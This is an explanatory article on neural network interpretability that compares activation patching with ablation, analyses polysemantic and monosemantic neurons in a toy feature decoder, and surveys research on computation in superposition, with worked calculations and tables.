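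Noising and denoising both change the output by 0.6, which is half of the 1.2 difference between the clean and corrupted outputs. They agree because the output is the sum of the two neurons' contributions. If another ReLU followed the output, the clean output would still be 0.8 and the corrupted one would be 0, while both patched outputs would be 0.2. Noising would then lower the output by 0.6, but denoising would raise it by only 0.2.

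Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, proved that the gap between the denoising and noising results measures an interaction between the patched component and the rest of the network. For one attention head in GPT-2 small, denoising raised the model's preference for the correct name by 2.58, while noising lowered it by only 0.29. Using only noising would rank this head far too low, because other parts of the network partly compensate when it is noised.

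Patching and ablation can also give different results. Setting h₂ to zero when x is 0.8 changes the output only from 0.8 to 0.9 because the neuron's activation is already close to zero for that input. Yet half of the difference between the two inputs passes through that neuron. Khemais (2026) formalized this distinction in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* for networks whose components add their contributions together. Ablation removes a component's contribution on one input, while patching adds the difference between its contributions on two inputs, so the size of one effect doesn't limit the size of the other.

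Khemais gives the example of a network that has two or more identical components and chooses between two answers by the sign of a score. On one input the score is −1, and each component contributes −0.5 to it. On a second input, each contributes +1. Patching one component's value from the second input into the first raises the first score by 1.5, to 0.5, which flips the answer. Ablating the component raises the score by only 0.5, to −0.5, so the answer stays the same. Each component therefore looks decisive under patching but not under ablation.

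The same thing happened in small transformers that Khemais trained to look up values in a list. Each query contained either a key from the list or a coded version of it, and a marker showed which. When Khemais patched the output of the first layer's block of neurons with its value from the other type of query, the answer flipped 85% of the time. But when Khemais ablated the weights that produce this output, the network still answered 57% of the affected queries correctly. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026), a companion paper, reports similar gaps in a pretrained model, where the effects of patching and ablating the same circuit differed by 0.22 to 0.85 in all five cases, on a scale where 1 means that patching fully restores the output.

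### Reading a group of neurons together

The weights show directly what the two neurons do as a pair. A neuron is linear while its ReLU stays active, so a group of active neurons computes a linear function. To find that function, one multiplies the weight into each neuron by the weight out of it and adds up the products:

1 × ½ + (−1) × (−½) = 1

The same calculation for the biases gives 1 × ½ + 1 × (−½) = 0, so their effects on the output cancel and the pair computes y = 1·x + 0. Each neuron supplies half of the slope, and the biases keep the ReLUs active.

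The effective linear map of a group of neurons shows what they compute together, which none of the ablations showed. For a group in the feature decoder, the map is the product L₂·L₁·P, using only the weights into and out of that group. It is a 512 by 512 matrix that describes how strongly each input feature affects each output.

Such a table is too large to read entry by entry, but its singular values summarize it. Every matrix has a set of perpendicular input directions, each of which it turns into an output direction and stretches or shrinks by a factor called a singular value. For example, the matrix with rows (½, ½) and (½, ½) replaces each of two numbers with their average, which discards the difference between them. It leaves (1, 1) unchanged and turns (1, −1) into (0, 0), so its singular values are 1 and 0.

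Jermyn and colleagues found that every singular value for the positive-bias neurons of one decoder was either zero or between 0.99 and 1.03. At most 64 can be above zero, because all information about the 512 features must pass through 64 inputs. A rotation also has singular values of 1, so proving that a group copies its input also requires checking that the output directions match the input directions.

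The effective linear map is valid only while the neurons stay active. At x = 2, h₂ is inactive, so the two-neuron network outputs 1.5 while the map predicts 2. Before relying on such a map, one should therefore check how often realistic inputs make neurons inactive.

### Why removing neurons one at a time can mislead

The replacement value can make the result of ablating a single neuron misleading. The result also depends on what the rest of the network can compute without that neuron.

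Ablating neurons one at a time can miss redundancy. Suppose the two-neuron network only has to report whether x is positive. Mean ablation of either neuron leaves an output of x/2, which always has the right sign, so neither neuron seems necessary. Ablating both makes the output zero for every input, so it no longer indicates whether x is positive.

Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, studied transformers trained on simple tasks such as reversing or sorting a sequence. Removing a group of early-layer components together did 14 times as much damage as predicted from removing each one alone.

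**Compensation by later components.** In a deeper network, removing one component changes the inputs to later ones, and some of them may compensate for the loss. GPT-2 small contains three attention heads that help write the correct name in the sentences about Mary and John. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three, but the model's preference for the correct name fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight backup heads had roughly tripled their contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. When they held the backup heads at their original outputs, the preference fell by a further 0.57. Removing the three main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

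While the main components are in place, a backup can look exactly like a component that does nothing. Gong and colleagues proved that no score based on a component's activation, gradient and individual ablation effect can always tell the two apart. They instead ablate each candidate twice, once in the intact network and once after removing the main components, and look for candidates whose effect is larger the second time. This method ranked a true backup above another head 94% of the time, compared to 67% for the best method that used only the intact network.

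Individual neurons can change roles in a similar way. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) examined nine neurons that normally worked against a verdict given by the language model Mistral-7B. Ablating the stronger of two neurons central to that verdict made four of the nine support it instead. Ablating both made eight do so.

This can't happen within the feature decoder. Its neurons are all in one layer and do not feed into one another, so removing one doesn't change the others' activations.

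**Joint effects on the loss.** The decoder's loss can still change in ways that individual ablations don't predict, because it depends on the square of the error. The two-neuron network has the same property:

| Ablation | Error without h₁ | Error without h₂ | Error without both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Mean | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.33 |

With zero ablation, removing both neurons does no more damage than removing one, because the second removal cancels the offset created by the first. With mean ablation, removing both does twice as much damage as the two separate removals combined. The pair is equally important in both cases, but adding up the individual results overstates its importance with zero ablation and understates it with mean ablation.

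Removing more of a network can do less harm. The name-completing circuit in GPT-2 small is known to consist of 26 attention heads. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced these heads' activations with those from a corrupted input, the model's preference for the correct name fell by 4.75. When they replaced the activations of all 144 heads, it fell by only 3.68. The other 118 heads helped the model while the circuit was intact, but pushed it towards the wrong name once the circuit was gone.

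A larger ablation can also produce the opposite error. In one network that Khemais trained, removing a single attention head made the network treat ordinary keys as coded 93% of the time, while it still answered 96% of coded queries correctly. When Khemais also removed the block of neurons in the same layer, the network treated coded keys as ordinary 98% of the time and answered nearly all ordinary queries correctly. From the first experiment alone, one might conclude that the head's function was to recognize ordinary keys.

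The interaction between two neurons is the effect of removing both minus the sum of the effects of removing each alone. Larger groups soon have too many combinations to test. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) measures all 4,096 subsets of 12 neurons, but the 65 positive-bias neurons of a decoder have about 3.7 × 10¹⁹ subsets.

The decoder's output is a sum with one term per neuron, so researchers can divide the neurons into groups and calculate exactly what each group adds to the output, without replacing any activations. Jermyn and colleagues grouped the neurons by the sign of their bias, which roughly separates the polysemantic neurons from the monosemantic ones. They then varied the strength of one feature at a time and plotted each group's contribution.

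## What do the remaining neurons compute in the feature decoder?

In the most monosemantic decoders, the remaining polysemantic neurons jointly compute a linear function that adds about one eighth of each feature's strength to that feature's output. The monosemantic neurons compute most of the rest of the output. Jermyn and colleagues found this by treating the polysemantic neurons as a group instead of interpreting them one at a time.

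### Splitting the network by bias

For each plot, Jermyn and colleagues raised one feature's strength, *a*, from 0 to 1 and kept the other 511 features at zero. One line shows what the positive-bias (polysemantic) neurons added to that feature's output, and another shows what the negative-bias (monosemantic) neurons added. A perfect decoder would output exactly *a*.

Neurons with biases close to zero can fall into either group. Jermyn and colleagues do not know what these neurons are for, but the neurons' weights are so small that moving them to the other group would barely change the plots.

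### Why monosemantic neurons ignore weak signals

In a decoder trained with a feature frequency of 1/64, the monosemantic part of the output stays at zero until the feature's strength reaches about 0.4, and then rises quickly. A single neuron is enough to produce this shape. If its input weights are scaled so that its feature contributes exactly a, a bias of −0.4 gives

h = max(0, a − 0.4)

The output is flat up to 0.4 and a sloped line above it. The bend at 0.4 is called a kink, and each ReLU neuron can add only one.

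Jermyn and colleagues attribute the flat part to interference. A typical training input has about eight active features, which overlap in the 64 numbers the network receives. A weak signal for a feature is therefore more likely to come from other features than from the feature itself.

A rough calculation, which is not in their paper, shows how large this interference is. Each feature has its own column in the compression matrix P, and a neuron can read a feature by multiplying the input by that column. If the columns have a length of about 1, two random columns have a product of typical size 1/√d, with either sign. On average Nε features are active, and a strength drawn evenly between 0 and 1 has a mean square of 1/3. The false signals therefore add up to a typical size of

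√(Nε/3) / √d

For 512 features, a frequency of 1/64 and 64 inputs, this is √(8/3)/8, or 0.20. The threshold of 0.4 is about twice as large.

It may seem wasteful to ignore a signal of twice the typical interference. But any given feature is absent from 63 inputs out of 64, so even unusual interference is common compared to the real thing. Because the loss is the squared error, the best output for a given reading is the average strength of the feature over all inputs that produce this reading, including those where the feature is absent. If the interference follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.20, the best outputs are:

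| Reading | Chance that the feature is present | Best output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1% | 0.003 |
| 0.4 | 5% | 0.02 |
| 0.6 | 37% | 0.22 |
| 0.8 | 94% | 0.69 |
| 1.0 | over 99% | 0.84 |

The best output is almost zero up to a reading of 0.4, rises steeply until about 0.8, and then rises more slowly. It always stays below the reading because the apparent feature might not be there. The trained decoder's output for strong features also stays below their true strength, and Jermyn and colleagues give the same reason.

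### What a second neuron adds

A single neuron gives the output only one kink, so it cannot reproduce a curve with three parts. If the neuron starts to fire at a feature strength of 0.4, a line from there through the best output at 0.8 would reach about 1.0 at full strength, which is too high. A line to the best output at full strength would pass through only 0.56 at 0.8, which is too low, so training has to produce a compromise.

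Some features have two monosemantic neurons, and for these the trained decoder's output has a second kink at about 0.8. The following weights are made up, but they show how the pair works:

1.7·max(0, a − 0.4) − 0.9·max(0, a − 0.8)

Between strengths of 0.4 and 0.8, only the first neuron fires, and the output rises with a slope of 1.7. Above 0.8 the second neuron fires too. Its output weight is negative, so the slope falls to 0.8. The output is 0.68 at a strength of 0.8 and 0.84 at full strength. Both are close to the best outputs in the table, but the output at a strength of 0.6 is still too high.

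Jermyn and colleagues describe the three parts as levels of confidence. Weak signals are probably interference, strong signals are almost certainly real, and the steep part in between connects the two. The second neuron therefore does not duplicate the first, even though both respond to the same feature. An ablation experiment could easily understate its importance, because a feature is stronger than 0.8 in only about one input out of 320. On nearly all inputs the second neuron is inactive, and removing it changes nothing.

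### The same neurons when features are rarer

If interference explains the thresholds, they should fall when fewer features are active at a time. Jermyn and colleagues checked this with a decoder trained at a frequency of 1/256, where an average input contains two features:

| | Frequency 1/64 | Frequency 1/256 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated interference | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| First kink | about 0.4 | about 0.3 |
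| Second kink, if there is one | about 0.8 | about 0.6 |

Both kinks moved down, and the outputs for strong features came closer to the true strengths. All three changes fit the explanation.

The interference halved, but the first kink moved down by only a quarter because the features are rarer in the second decoder. Detecting a feature that is present in one input out of 256 takes stronger evidence, relative to the noise, than detecting one that is present in one out of 64. The bell-curve calculation gives a 7% chance that the feature is present at a reading of 0.3 in the second decoder, similar to the 5% chance at 0.4 in the first, so both decoders start to respond at about the same level of confidence.

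The second kink fits less well. By the same calculation, a reading of 0.5 in the second decoder already gives a probability of over 99% that the feature is present, so the steep part should end before 0.6. The mismatch probably comes from assuming that the interference follows a bell curve. When only two features are active, the interference is usually tiny, but large values are more common than a bell curve implies.

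The two decoders differed in bias decay as well as feature frequency. During training, the first decoder's biases decayed ten times faster than the second's. The decay stopped halfway through training in both cases, but the comparison would be cleaner if the rates had been the same.

### A straight line under every output

The polysemantic group, by contrast, makes a nearly linear contribution to most features' outputs in the decoder with a frequency of 1/64. The contribution starts within 0.005 of zero and rises with a slope between 0.09 and 0.16. The slope typically changes by less than 0.01 as the feature goes from absent to full strength, even though the group's 65 ReLU neurons could bend the line in 65 places.

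For a feature with one monosemantic neuron, the full output is therefore approximately

y = s·a + v·max(0, a − 0.4)

where s is the slope from the polysemantic group and v is the product of the monosemantic neuron's input and output weights. With two monosemantic neurons, there is another ReLU term.

The straight lines show only how each feature affects its own output. The group's effective linear map also includes each feature's effect on the other outputs. The diagonal entries of the map are the slopes of the lines, and the off-diagonal entries are the false signals that each feature adds to other features' outputs.

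The polysemantic neurons' map is close to a low-rank version of the identity matrix. The identity matrix copies all 512 features perfectly, and all 512 of its singular values are 1. The neurons' map has only 64 singular values close to 1, one for each input, and the rest are zero. It copies all the information about the features that survives the compression and loses the rest.

This also explains the positive biases, which keep the ReLUs active, as in the two-neuron network that copied a single number. The output weights cancel the biases almost completely, leaving less than 0.005 at each output.

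It is less clear how well this works on realistic inputs, because the straight lines come from inputs with only one active feature. By the same rough estimate as before, a typical training input with eight active features moves the neurons' weighted sums about 1.6 times as far as one feature at full strength. The effective map is no longer exact when the polysemantic neurons become inactive, and Jermyn and colleagues do not report how often this happens on such inputs.

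### Why the slope is about one eighth

Jermyn and colleagues think the straight line mainly corrects the decoder's confidence. Below the threshold, the monosemantic neurons output zero, but the best estimate is never exactly zero because a feature with a weak signal may still be present. The line compensates by tilting every output slightly upwards. The slopes are similar, which makes sense because all features are equally common and need about the same correction.

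Correcting for each feature's chance of being present explains the direction of the effect but probably not its size. In the table of best outputs, the best output for a reading of 0.2 is 0.003. A slope of one eighth gives 0.025, about eight times as much. If the line were only this correction, it should be much flatter.

The number of inputs gives a better estimate. Suppose there are only two features and the network receives only their sum, say 1. The features might be 1 and 0, or 0.3 and 0.7, so their difference is unknown. A linear decoder does best to output 0.5 for each. It replaces both features with their average, so the slope of each output with respect to its own feature is ½.

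The same split works for any compression matrix. *Deep Decomposition Learning for Inverse Imaging Problems* (2019) and *NullFlow* (2026) both use it to reconstruct images from incomplete measurements. Written for the decoder, it is

f = P⁺P·f + (I − P⁺P)·f

Here, I is the identity matrix and P⁺ is the pseudoinverse of P. Multiplying the compressed input by P⁺ gives the feature list with the smallest norm that could have produced that input. The first term is the part of the features that the input determines exactly. The second does not affect the network's input, because multiplying it by P gives zero.

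The matrix P⁺P is a projection, which means that applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once. It has d singular values of 1, and all others are zero. This is the pattern that Jermyn and colleagues found, but they did not use it to calculate the slopes. The calculation, which is original here, takes one step. The diagonal entries of a projection always add up to the number of its nonzero singular values, so the average slope is

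d/N = 64/512 = 0.125

The diagonal entries of a projection onto 64 randomly oriented dimensions out of 512 average 64/512 = 0.125, the midpoint of the measured range of 0.09 to 0.16. The spread also fits, since about 90% of these entries fall within that range, and Jermyn and colleagues gave the range for "most features".

The slopes also reveal whether the output directions match the input directions, which can't be determined from the singular values. If the directions were unrelated, the diagonal entries would average about zero. With 64 singular values of 1, the average diagonal entry can't exceed 0.125, and it reaches this value only if every output direction matches its input direction. Slopes that center on 0.125 are therefore good evidence that the group copies its input.

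The effect on the loss is small but reliable. Take a single feature at a strength of 0.3, which is below the threshold of the monosemantic neurons:

- If the decoder outputs nothing, the squared error is 0.3², or 0.090.
- With an average slope, the polysemantic group outputs 0.0375 for this feature, and the squared error on its output falls to 0.069.
- The group also produces false signals of about 0.004 on each of the other 511 outputs, which add 0.010.

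The total is 0.079, one eighth less than before. The reduction is one eighth at any strength, and averages one eighth for any mixture of features, as long as no monosemantic neuron fires.

This suggests that the two kinds of neurons have different roles. The polysemantic neurons compute what the input determines with certainty, which takes only a linear function. Recovering the invisible part requires estimating which features are present. A linear function can't do this, but the monosemantic neurons can because their activation functions have kinks.

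For the two groups to fit together perfectly, a monosemantic neuron would have to raise its own feature's output and also cancel the small false signals that the polysemantic group sends to the other 511 outputs because of that feature. This would require many small output weights, mostly too small to notice in a plot of one feature's output. Jermyn and colleagues do not report these weights, but anyone who retrains the decoder could look for them.

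The two explanations of the slope also make different predictions. If the line reflects how likely each feature is to be present, it should become flatter as features become rarer. If the line copies what the input determines, its slope should be about the same at every feature frequency but vary with the number of inputs, from about 0.06 for 32 inputs to 0.25 for 128. Jermyn and colleagues give exact slopes for only one decoder, so their figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

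### Why there are 65 neurons and not 64

A map that passes through 64 inputs has at most 64 nonzero singular values, so Jermyn and colleagues argue that using many more than 64 neurons gains nothing. But they could not explain why the number of neurons was always slightly higher than the number of inputs. A likely reason is that the decoder's outputs have no biases. This argument is also new to this report, although parts of it are known mathematics.

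The simplest case has one input x. A single neuron with a bias of 1 computes max(0, x + 1). While active, it passes on x but also adds 1 to the output. Since the output has no bias, only another neuron can subtract that 1. The two-neuron network did this with a second neuron that had the same bias but opposite input and output weights.

Two inputs take three neurons. The three arrows from the triangle of features A, B and C can serve as both input and output weights:

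h_A = max(0, A·x + 1), h_B = max(0, B·x + 1), h_C = max(0, C·x + 1)

y = ⅔·(h_A·A + h_B·B + h_C·C)

For x = (0.6, 0.2), the activations are about 1.60, 0.87 and 0.53, and the output is (0.6, 0.2) again. Each neuron's bias adds an arrow to the sum, but the three arrows point in evenly spaced directions and cancel out.

In general, let V be the matrix of weights into the group, W the matrix of weights out of it, and b the list of biases. While all neurons in the group are active, they output

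W·(V·x + b) = W·V·x + W·b

The first term is the copy, and the second is a constant offset that should be zero. If the group has exactly d neurons, the d columns of W must be linearly independent to pass on d independent numbers, meaning that no column is a weighted sum of the others. But then W·b is zero only if every bias is zero, and neurons with zero bias would be inactive for about half of all inputs. A group with positive biases and no offset therefore needs at least d + 1 neurons.

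The closest earlier result is in *Theoretical Exploration of Solutions of Feedforward ReLU Networks* (Huang, 2022), published nine months before the work on the decoder. It shows that d + 1 neurons are also enough. If d + 1 neurons are active throughout a region, and their weights and biases are linearly independent, the output weights can be chosen to produce any linear function in that region without an output bias. *On the Principles of ReLU Networks with One Hidden Layer* (Huang, 2024) calls any further always-active neurons "redundant". Both papers are about ReLU networks in general and do not mention polysemantic neurons.

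There is another way to copy numbers through ReLUs, without any biases. As *The injectivity threshold of a Gaussian ReLU layer* (2026) points out, max(0, x) and max(0, −x) together preserve x, since subtracting the second from the first gives x back. One of the two neurons is always silent, and the other carries the value. This takes two neurons per input, or 2d in total. The counts clearly favor the first design:

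| Inputs (d) | Neurons counted | Positive biases (d + 1) | Opposed pairs (2d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 33 | 33 | 64 |
| 64 | 65 | 65 | 128 |
| 128 | 130 | 129 | 256 |

The same two limits appear in geometry. A positive basis is a set of arrows that can reach every point in a space by being added and stretched but never reversed, with no unnecessary arrows in the set. ReLU neurons can't reverse their arrows either, because their activations can't be negative. *On the Cardinality of Positively Linearly Independent Sets* (2015) notes that a positive basis of an n-dimensional space has between n + 1 and 2n arrows. In the plane, the triangle is the smallest positive basis, and two opposed pairs at right angles form the largest.

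The argument gives a minimum but does not prove that training must reach it. With 128 inputs, there was one more neuron than necessary. That neuron may be redundant in Huang's sense, or it may do something else and merely have a bias above the 0.05 cutoff that Jermyn and colleagues used for this count. The offset also doesn't need to be exactly zero. A group of 64 neurons could make it fairly small by using nearly parallel input weights and large output weights of opposite signs, but one extra neuron removes it completely.

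It is less clear why training produced positive biases instead of opposed pairs. The decoder had 1,024 neurons, including some that contributed almost nothing, so it had room for 128 neurons in pairs. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) did find such pairs in sparse autoencoders trained on the language models GPT-2 and Gemma 2, among the most frequently active units. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) worked out the best solution for an autoencoder representing a single number. That solution uses one unit if the number is usually zero, and two opposed units if it usually isn't.

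The difference may come from how the networks are trained. Sparse autoencoders are trained to keep few units active, and in an opposed pair at most one unit is active at a time. The decoder's loss depends only on its errors, so training does not penalize it for keeping 65 neurons active on nearly every input.

Setting one of these neurons to zero creates a false offset, as it did in the two-neuron network. Without h_A, for example, the three-neuron network outputs (−0.67, 0) for an input of (0, 0). Zero-ablating the 65 neurons one at a time would therefore make each look more important than it is.

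### What to expect in the other tasks

Jermyn and colleagues carried out this analysis only for highly monosemantic feature decoders, though they expected it to work for the re-projector and the absolute-value task too. If the polysemantic neurons copy what the input determines, the two tasks should give different results.

The re-projector has to output Q·f, a second random compression of the features. A linear function can still turn the part of the features that the input determines into the corresponding part of the output. The effective map would be Q·P⁺P instead of an approximate identity, but it would have to pass through the same 64 inputs, so the network should contain a similar group of up to about 65 always-active neurons.

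In the absolute-value task, a linear copy should be useless. The features are equally likely to be positive or negative, and flipping all their signs flips the sign of the input but leaves the correct output unchanged. A linear term would also change sign, so it would raise the output for one of the two inputs and lower it by the same amount for the other. Any polysemantic neurons in a highly monosemantic absolute-value network should therefore compute something else.

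## Can a network made mostly of polysemantic neurons be explained?

Jermyn and colleagues explained the decoders with 65 polysemantic neurons, but not the equally accurate decoders whose neurons were mostly polysemantic. They ruled out one simple explanation, that each polysemantic neuron cancels the interference between two particular features, because such a neuron would respond to few features and these respond to most of the 512. Their other analyses did not reveal the algorithm these decoders use.

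Since then, other researchers have trained networks in which every neuron is polysemantic and have explained most of how they work. These networks have fewer neurons than functions to compute, so the functions have to share neurons. The researchers made progress by asking which set of neurons each feature activates, instead of what each neuron means.

### 28 functions from 14 neurons

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, studied a task in which each feature is either present (1) or absent (0). For every pair of features, the network has to report whether both are present, which is the logical operation AND. One ReLU neuron can do this for one pair:

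max(0, A + B − 1)

The AND of two features, A and B, is 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise. Computing it for every pair, with one neuron each, takes 28 neurons for 8 features and almost 500,000 for 1,000 features.

The design of Hänni and colleagues needs far fewer neurons. Each neuron reads a random subset of the features with weights of 1 and has a bias of −1, so it fires only if at least two features in its subset are present. Averaging the activations of all neurons that read both feature A and feature B indicates whether both are present.

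Random subsets work well only in large networks, but a carefully chosen code can show the principle with 14 neurons. In this example, which is not from their paper, eight features, A to H, are the corners of a cube, and each neuron reads four corners. Six neurons each read a different face, six each read a different rectangle that cuts diagonally through the cube, and the other two each read a different set of four corners, no two of which share an edge. Any two features then have exactly three neurons in common, and any three have exactly one.

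Suppose A and B are present. The three neurons that read both have an activation of 1, and the other 11 are silent:

| Pair | Neurons that read both | Activations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | ABCD, ABEF, ABGH | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| A and C | ABCD, ACEG, ACFH | 1, 0, 0 | 0.33 |
| C and D | ABCD, CDEF, CDGH | 1, 0, 0 | 0.33 |
| C and E | ACEG, BCEH, CDEF | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

The true pair stands out, although neuron ABCD alone cannot distinguish the pair A and B from five other pairs. With three features present, true pairs average 1.33 and false ones at most 0.67, so a threshold of 0.8 still gives the right answer for all 28 pairs. With four features present, a false pair can reach 1, and the code fails. As with the triangle of three features in two dimensions, sharing works only when few features are active at once.

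The usual way to list what a neuron responds to is to show the network one feature at a time. That would fail here because no single feature overcomes the bias of −1, so all 14 neurons would stay inactive.

Hänni and colleagues count a set of functions as computed if each function has a weighted sum of the activations that gives its value to within ε on every allowed input. If the number of features present at a time stays fixed, the error of their random code shrinks roughly as 1/√d for d neurons. The number of neurons the code needs grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of features.

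These statements describe very large networks. In the proof, each neuron reads a given feature with probability (log m)²/√d, where m is the number of features and d is the number of neurons in the layer. For 100 features, this value is greater than 1, and so can't be a probability, unless the layer has at least 450 neurons. Counting only neurons also leaves out the parameters that sharing requires, because each pair needs its own list of weights to read it off. Adler and Shavit prove in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that for a broad class of problems, computing m′ outputs this way takes at least on the order of m′ log m′ parameters.

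A network will not necessarily find such a code just because one exists. In *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem*, a network trained on the same AND task learned a dense solution in which every neuron helps to compute every output. *Compressed Computation* (2025), the paper on this result, reports that the input weights took only two values, but that this was not essential, because training the second layer with the first frozen at random weights still produced a similar pattern of read-off weights.

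Hänni and colleagues had proved something close to this. The AND of any pair of input features can be read, with a small error, from a wide enough layer of random, untrained neurons. Being able to read a function from a layer is therefore weak evidence that training put it there.

### A misleading success

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) wanted a test case for methods that split a network's weights into separate mechanisms, so they trained a network that seemed to compute in superposition. It had to compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs using 50 ReLU neurons. Most inputs were zero at any time, and the rest were random numbers between −1 and 1.

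If features don't share neurons, 50 neurons can compute 50 of the ReLUs exactly and ignore the other 50. An ignored feature causes no error when it is negative and an average squared error of 1/3 when it is positive. The average error is therefore 1/6 per ignored feature and 1/12, or about 0.083, across all 100 features. On sparse inputs, the trained network had a lower loss than this, which suggested that its neurons were computing more than 50 functions.

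Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found a different cause. The network represented its 100 inputs as random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions, and a residual connection carried them past the neurons straight to the output. Random directions in such a space are only nearly perpendicular. The product of two of them typically has a size of 1/√1000, or about 0.03. Each input therefore leaked slightly into the other 99 outputs, and the neurons had to correct these leaks as well as compute the ReLUs. Their actual task was

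y = ReLU(x) + M·x

where the mixing matrix M describes the leaks.

When Bhagat and colleagues trained the network without M, its loss on sparse inputs no longer fell below 0.083. With random mixing matrices, the loss fell as the entries grew, until their typical size reached about 0.03. They also trained a network with mixing and then continued training it without mixing, and the loss went straight back to 0.083. This rules out that mixing merely helped training find a good solution that would have worked without it.

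The harder task gives a lower loss, probably because the mixing makes the required output larger along some directions and smaller along others. Fifty neurons can then cover the 50 directions that matter most and lose little on the rest, whereas without mixing every direction matters equally. Consistent with this, Bhagat and colleagues found that the neurons mostly read and wrote along the 50 directions that M favors most. But when they tried to build the weights from M themselves, the loss was higher than the trained network's, so they consider the model only partly explained.

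### The fourth power of the error

Removing the residual connection left a clean task, but training still led to the solution that ignores half the features. In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) got a different solution by using a loss that averages the fourth power of the errors instead of the square.

The triangle of features shows why this matters. Suppose exactly one of three features is present, and the network can store only two numbers. It can represent two features perfectly and drop the third, or arrange all three in a triangle and multiply the readings by 2/3. In the triangle, the present feature then reads 2/3 and the absent ones −1/3 each, so all three errors have a size of 1/3:

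| | Drop one feature | Triangle |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared error, summed over outputs | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Average fourth power, summed over outputs | 1/3 | 1/27 |

In a post on toy models of superposition, Linda and Phil calculated the tie in the first row and found the same tie for four features in three dimensions. They expect it to hold more generally but have no complete proof. In their small experiments, squared error produced arrangements with no clear pattern, while the fourth power of the error kept the features apart.

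The toy models of Elhage and colleagues did learn the triangle when trained with squared error, because a ReLU at the output set the negative interference to zero. The networks discussed here have linear outputs, so the interference remains.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained their network with each of its 100 inputs active 2% of the time, so two were active on average. The network learned half the features and ignored the rest when trained on squared error, but learned all 100 about equally well when trained on the fourth power of the error. They measured unevenness by dividing the standard deviation of the features' errors by their mean, which gave 0.999 for squared error and 0.031 for the fourth power. Exponents of 2.5, 3, 6 and 8 gave results about as even as the fourth power did.

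The trained network's errors are evenly spread, and its fourth-power loss is also low. A network that computes half the features perfectly and ignores the others has about 28 times the loss, or 26 times with the best constant offset added to the ignored outputs. Because the trained network has no residual connection to exploit, sharing neurons is the only plausible way for it to achieve this lower loss.

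However, the result depends on the error measure. The network computes all 100 functions approximately, not exactly, and training with squared error does not favor such a solution.

### A codeword for every feature

The explanation starts with the 5,000 input weights, one for each neuron-feature pair, which fall into two separate groups. Most are slightly negative, at −0.02 ± 0.01, and a minority are clearly positive, at 0.34 ± 0.06. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim use the term "codeword" for the set of neurons to which a feature has large weights. Each codeword contains 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords.

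A neuron with 11 equal responses scores 1/11, or about 0.09, on the monosemanticity measure used for the decoders, so every neuron in this network is clearly polysemantic.

For a feature whose codeword has six neurons, the network works as follows:

1. If the feature is at +1, its six neurons reach about 0.34 each. The other 44 receive −0.02 and stay silent.
2. If the feature is at −1, its six neurons receive −0.34 and stay silent. The other 44 reach only about 0.02 each.
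3. The output weights turn the pattern of active neurons back into 100 numbers. If the six codeword neurons are active, the matching output is large. If they are silent, it is close to zero.

So the six neurons together compute the ReLU of this feature, and each also helps compute about ten other features. Two codewords share only about half a neuron on average, so features rarely interfere with each other much.

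The output weights closely match a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights, which also described the linear part of the feature decoder. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim treated each as a single vector and found a cosine similarity of 0.996, where 1 means identical up to scale. Because codewords overlap so little, the output weights read each feature from roughly the same neurons that it activates.

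If the set of active neurons (the codeword) identifies a feature, then moving one feature's activations to another feature's codeword should make the second feature's output the largest. Suppose feature i activates its five neurons at 0.30, 0.33, 0.34, 0.36 and 0.40. The experimenters would put these values on feature j's five neurons and calculate the outputs. They did this for every pair of features whose codewords have the same number of neurons, and j's output was the largest every time.

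This confirms that the choice of neurons matters and the exact strengths do not. The test is not very demanding, though, because the strengths differ little to begin with and it checks only which output is largest, not whether its value is right.

The network outputs only about 0.81 for a feature of strength 1. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim attribute the shortfall to interference, because smaller output weights also shrink the false signals on the many inactive features.

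A rough calculation, which is not in their paper, gives almost the same number. The pseudoinverse of a map from 100 features to 50 numbers returns half of each feature's strength on average, for the same reason that the slope in the feature decoder was 64/512. It also produces false signals with a typical size of 0.05 on the other 99 outputs. Multiplying the output weights by a scale c multiplies both, so the fourth-power loss for one feature at full strength is about

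(1 − c/2)⁴ + 99·(0.05c)⁴

This is smallest at c = 1.65, where the recovered value of the feature is 0.82. The calculation assumes that only one feature is active and that the false signals are equally large. Allowing for several active features would lower the result somewhat, so the close match is partly luck.

The same calculation shows why squared error does not favor the code. With squared error, the best scale would be 1, giving an error of about 0.25 on the feature itself and 0.25 on the others combined. The total of 0.5 equals the average error from ignoring half of the features.

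### How much of the network three numbers explain

To test this explanation, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rebuilt the network from it. They kept the codewords but replaced the 10,000 trained weights with three numbers: the input weight within a codeword, the input weight outside it, and the scale of the pseudoinverse. After they fitted these numbers, the rebuilt network's loss was 1.13 times that of the trained network.

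They then replaced the learned codewords with designed ones. When every codeword had five neurons and every neuron belonged to the same number of codewords, the loss was 1.67 times that of the trained network. Randomly exchanging neurons between codewords, and keeping only exchanges that did not increase the total squared overlap, reduced this to 1.12 times. The same procedure reduced the loss of fully random codes from 1.90 to 1.36 times the trained loss. Someone who has never seen the trained weights can therefore build a network that works almost as well. Performance depends on the codewords overlapping little and evenly, not on which neurons belong to which feature.

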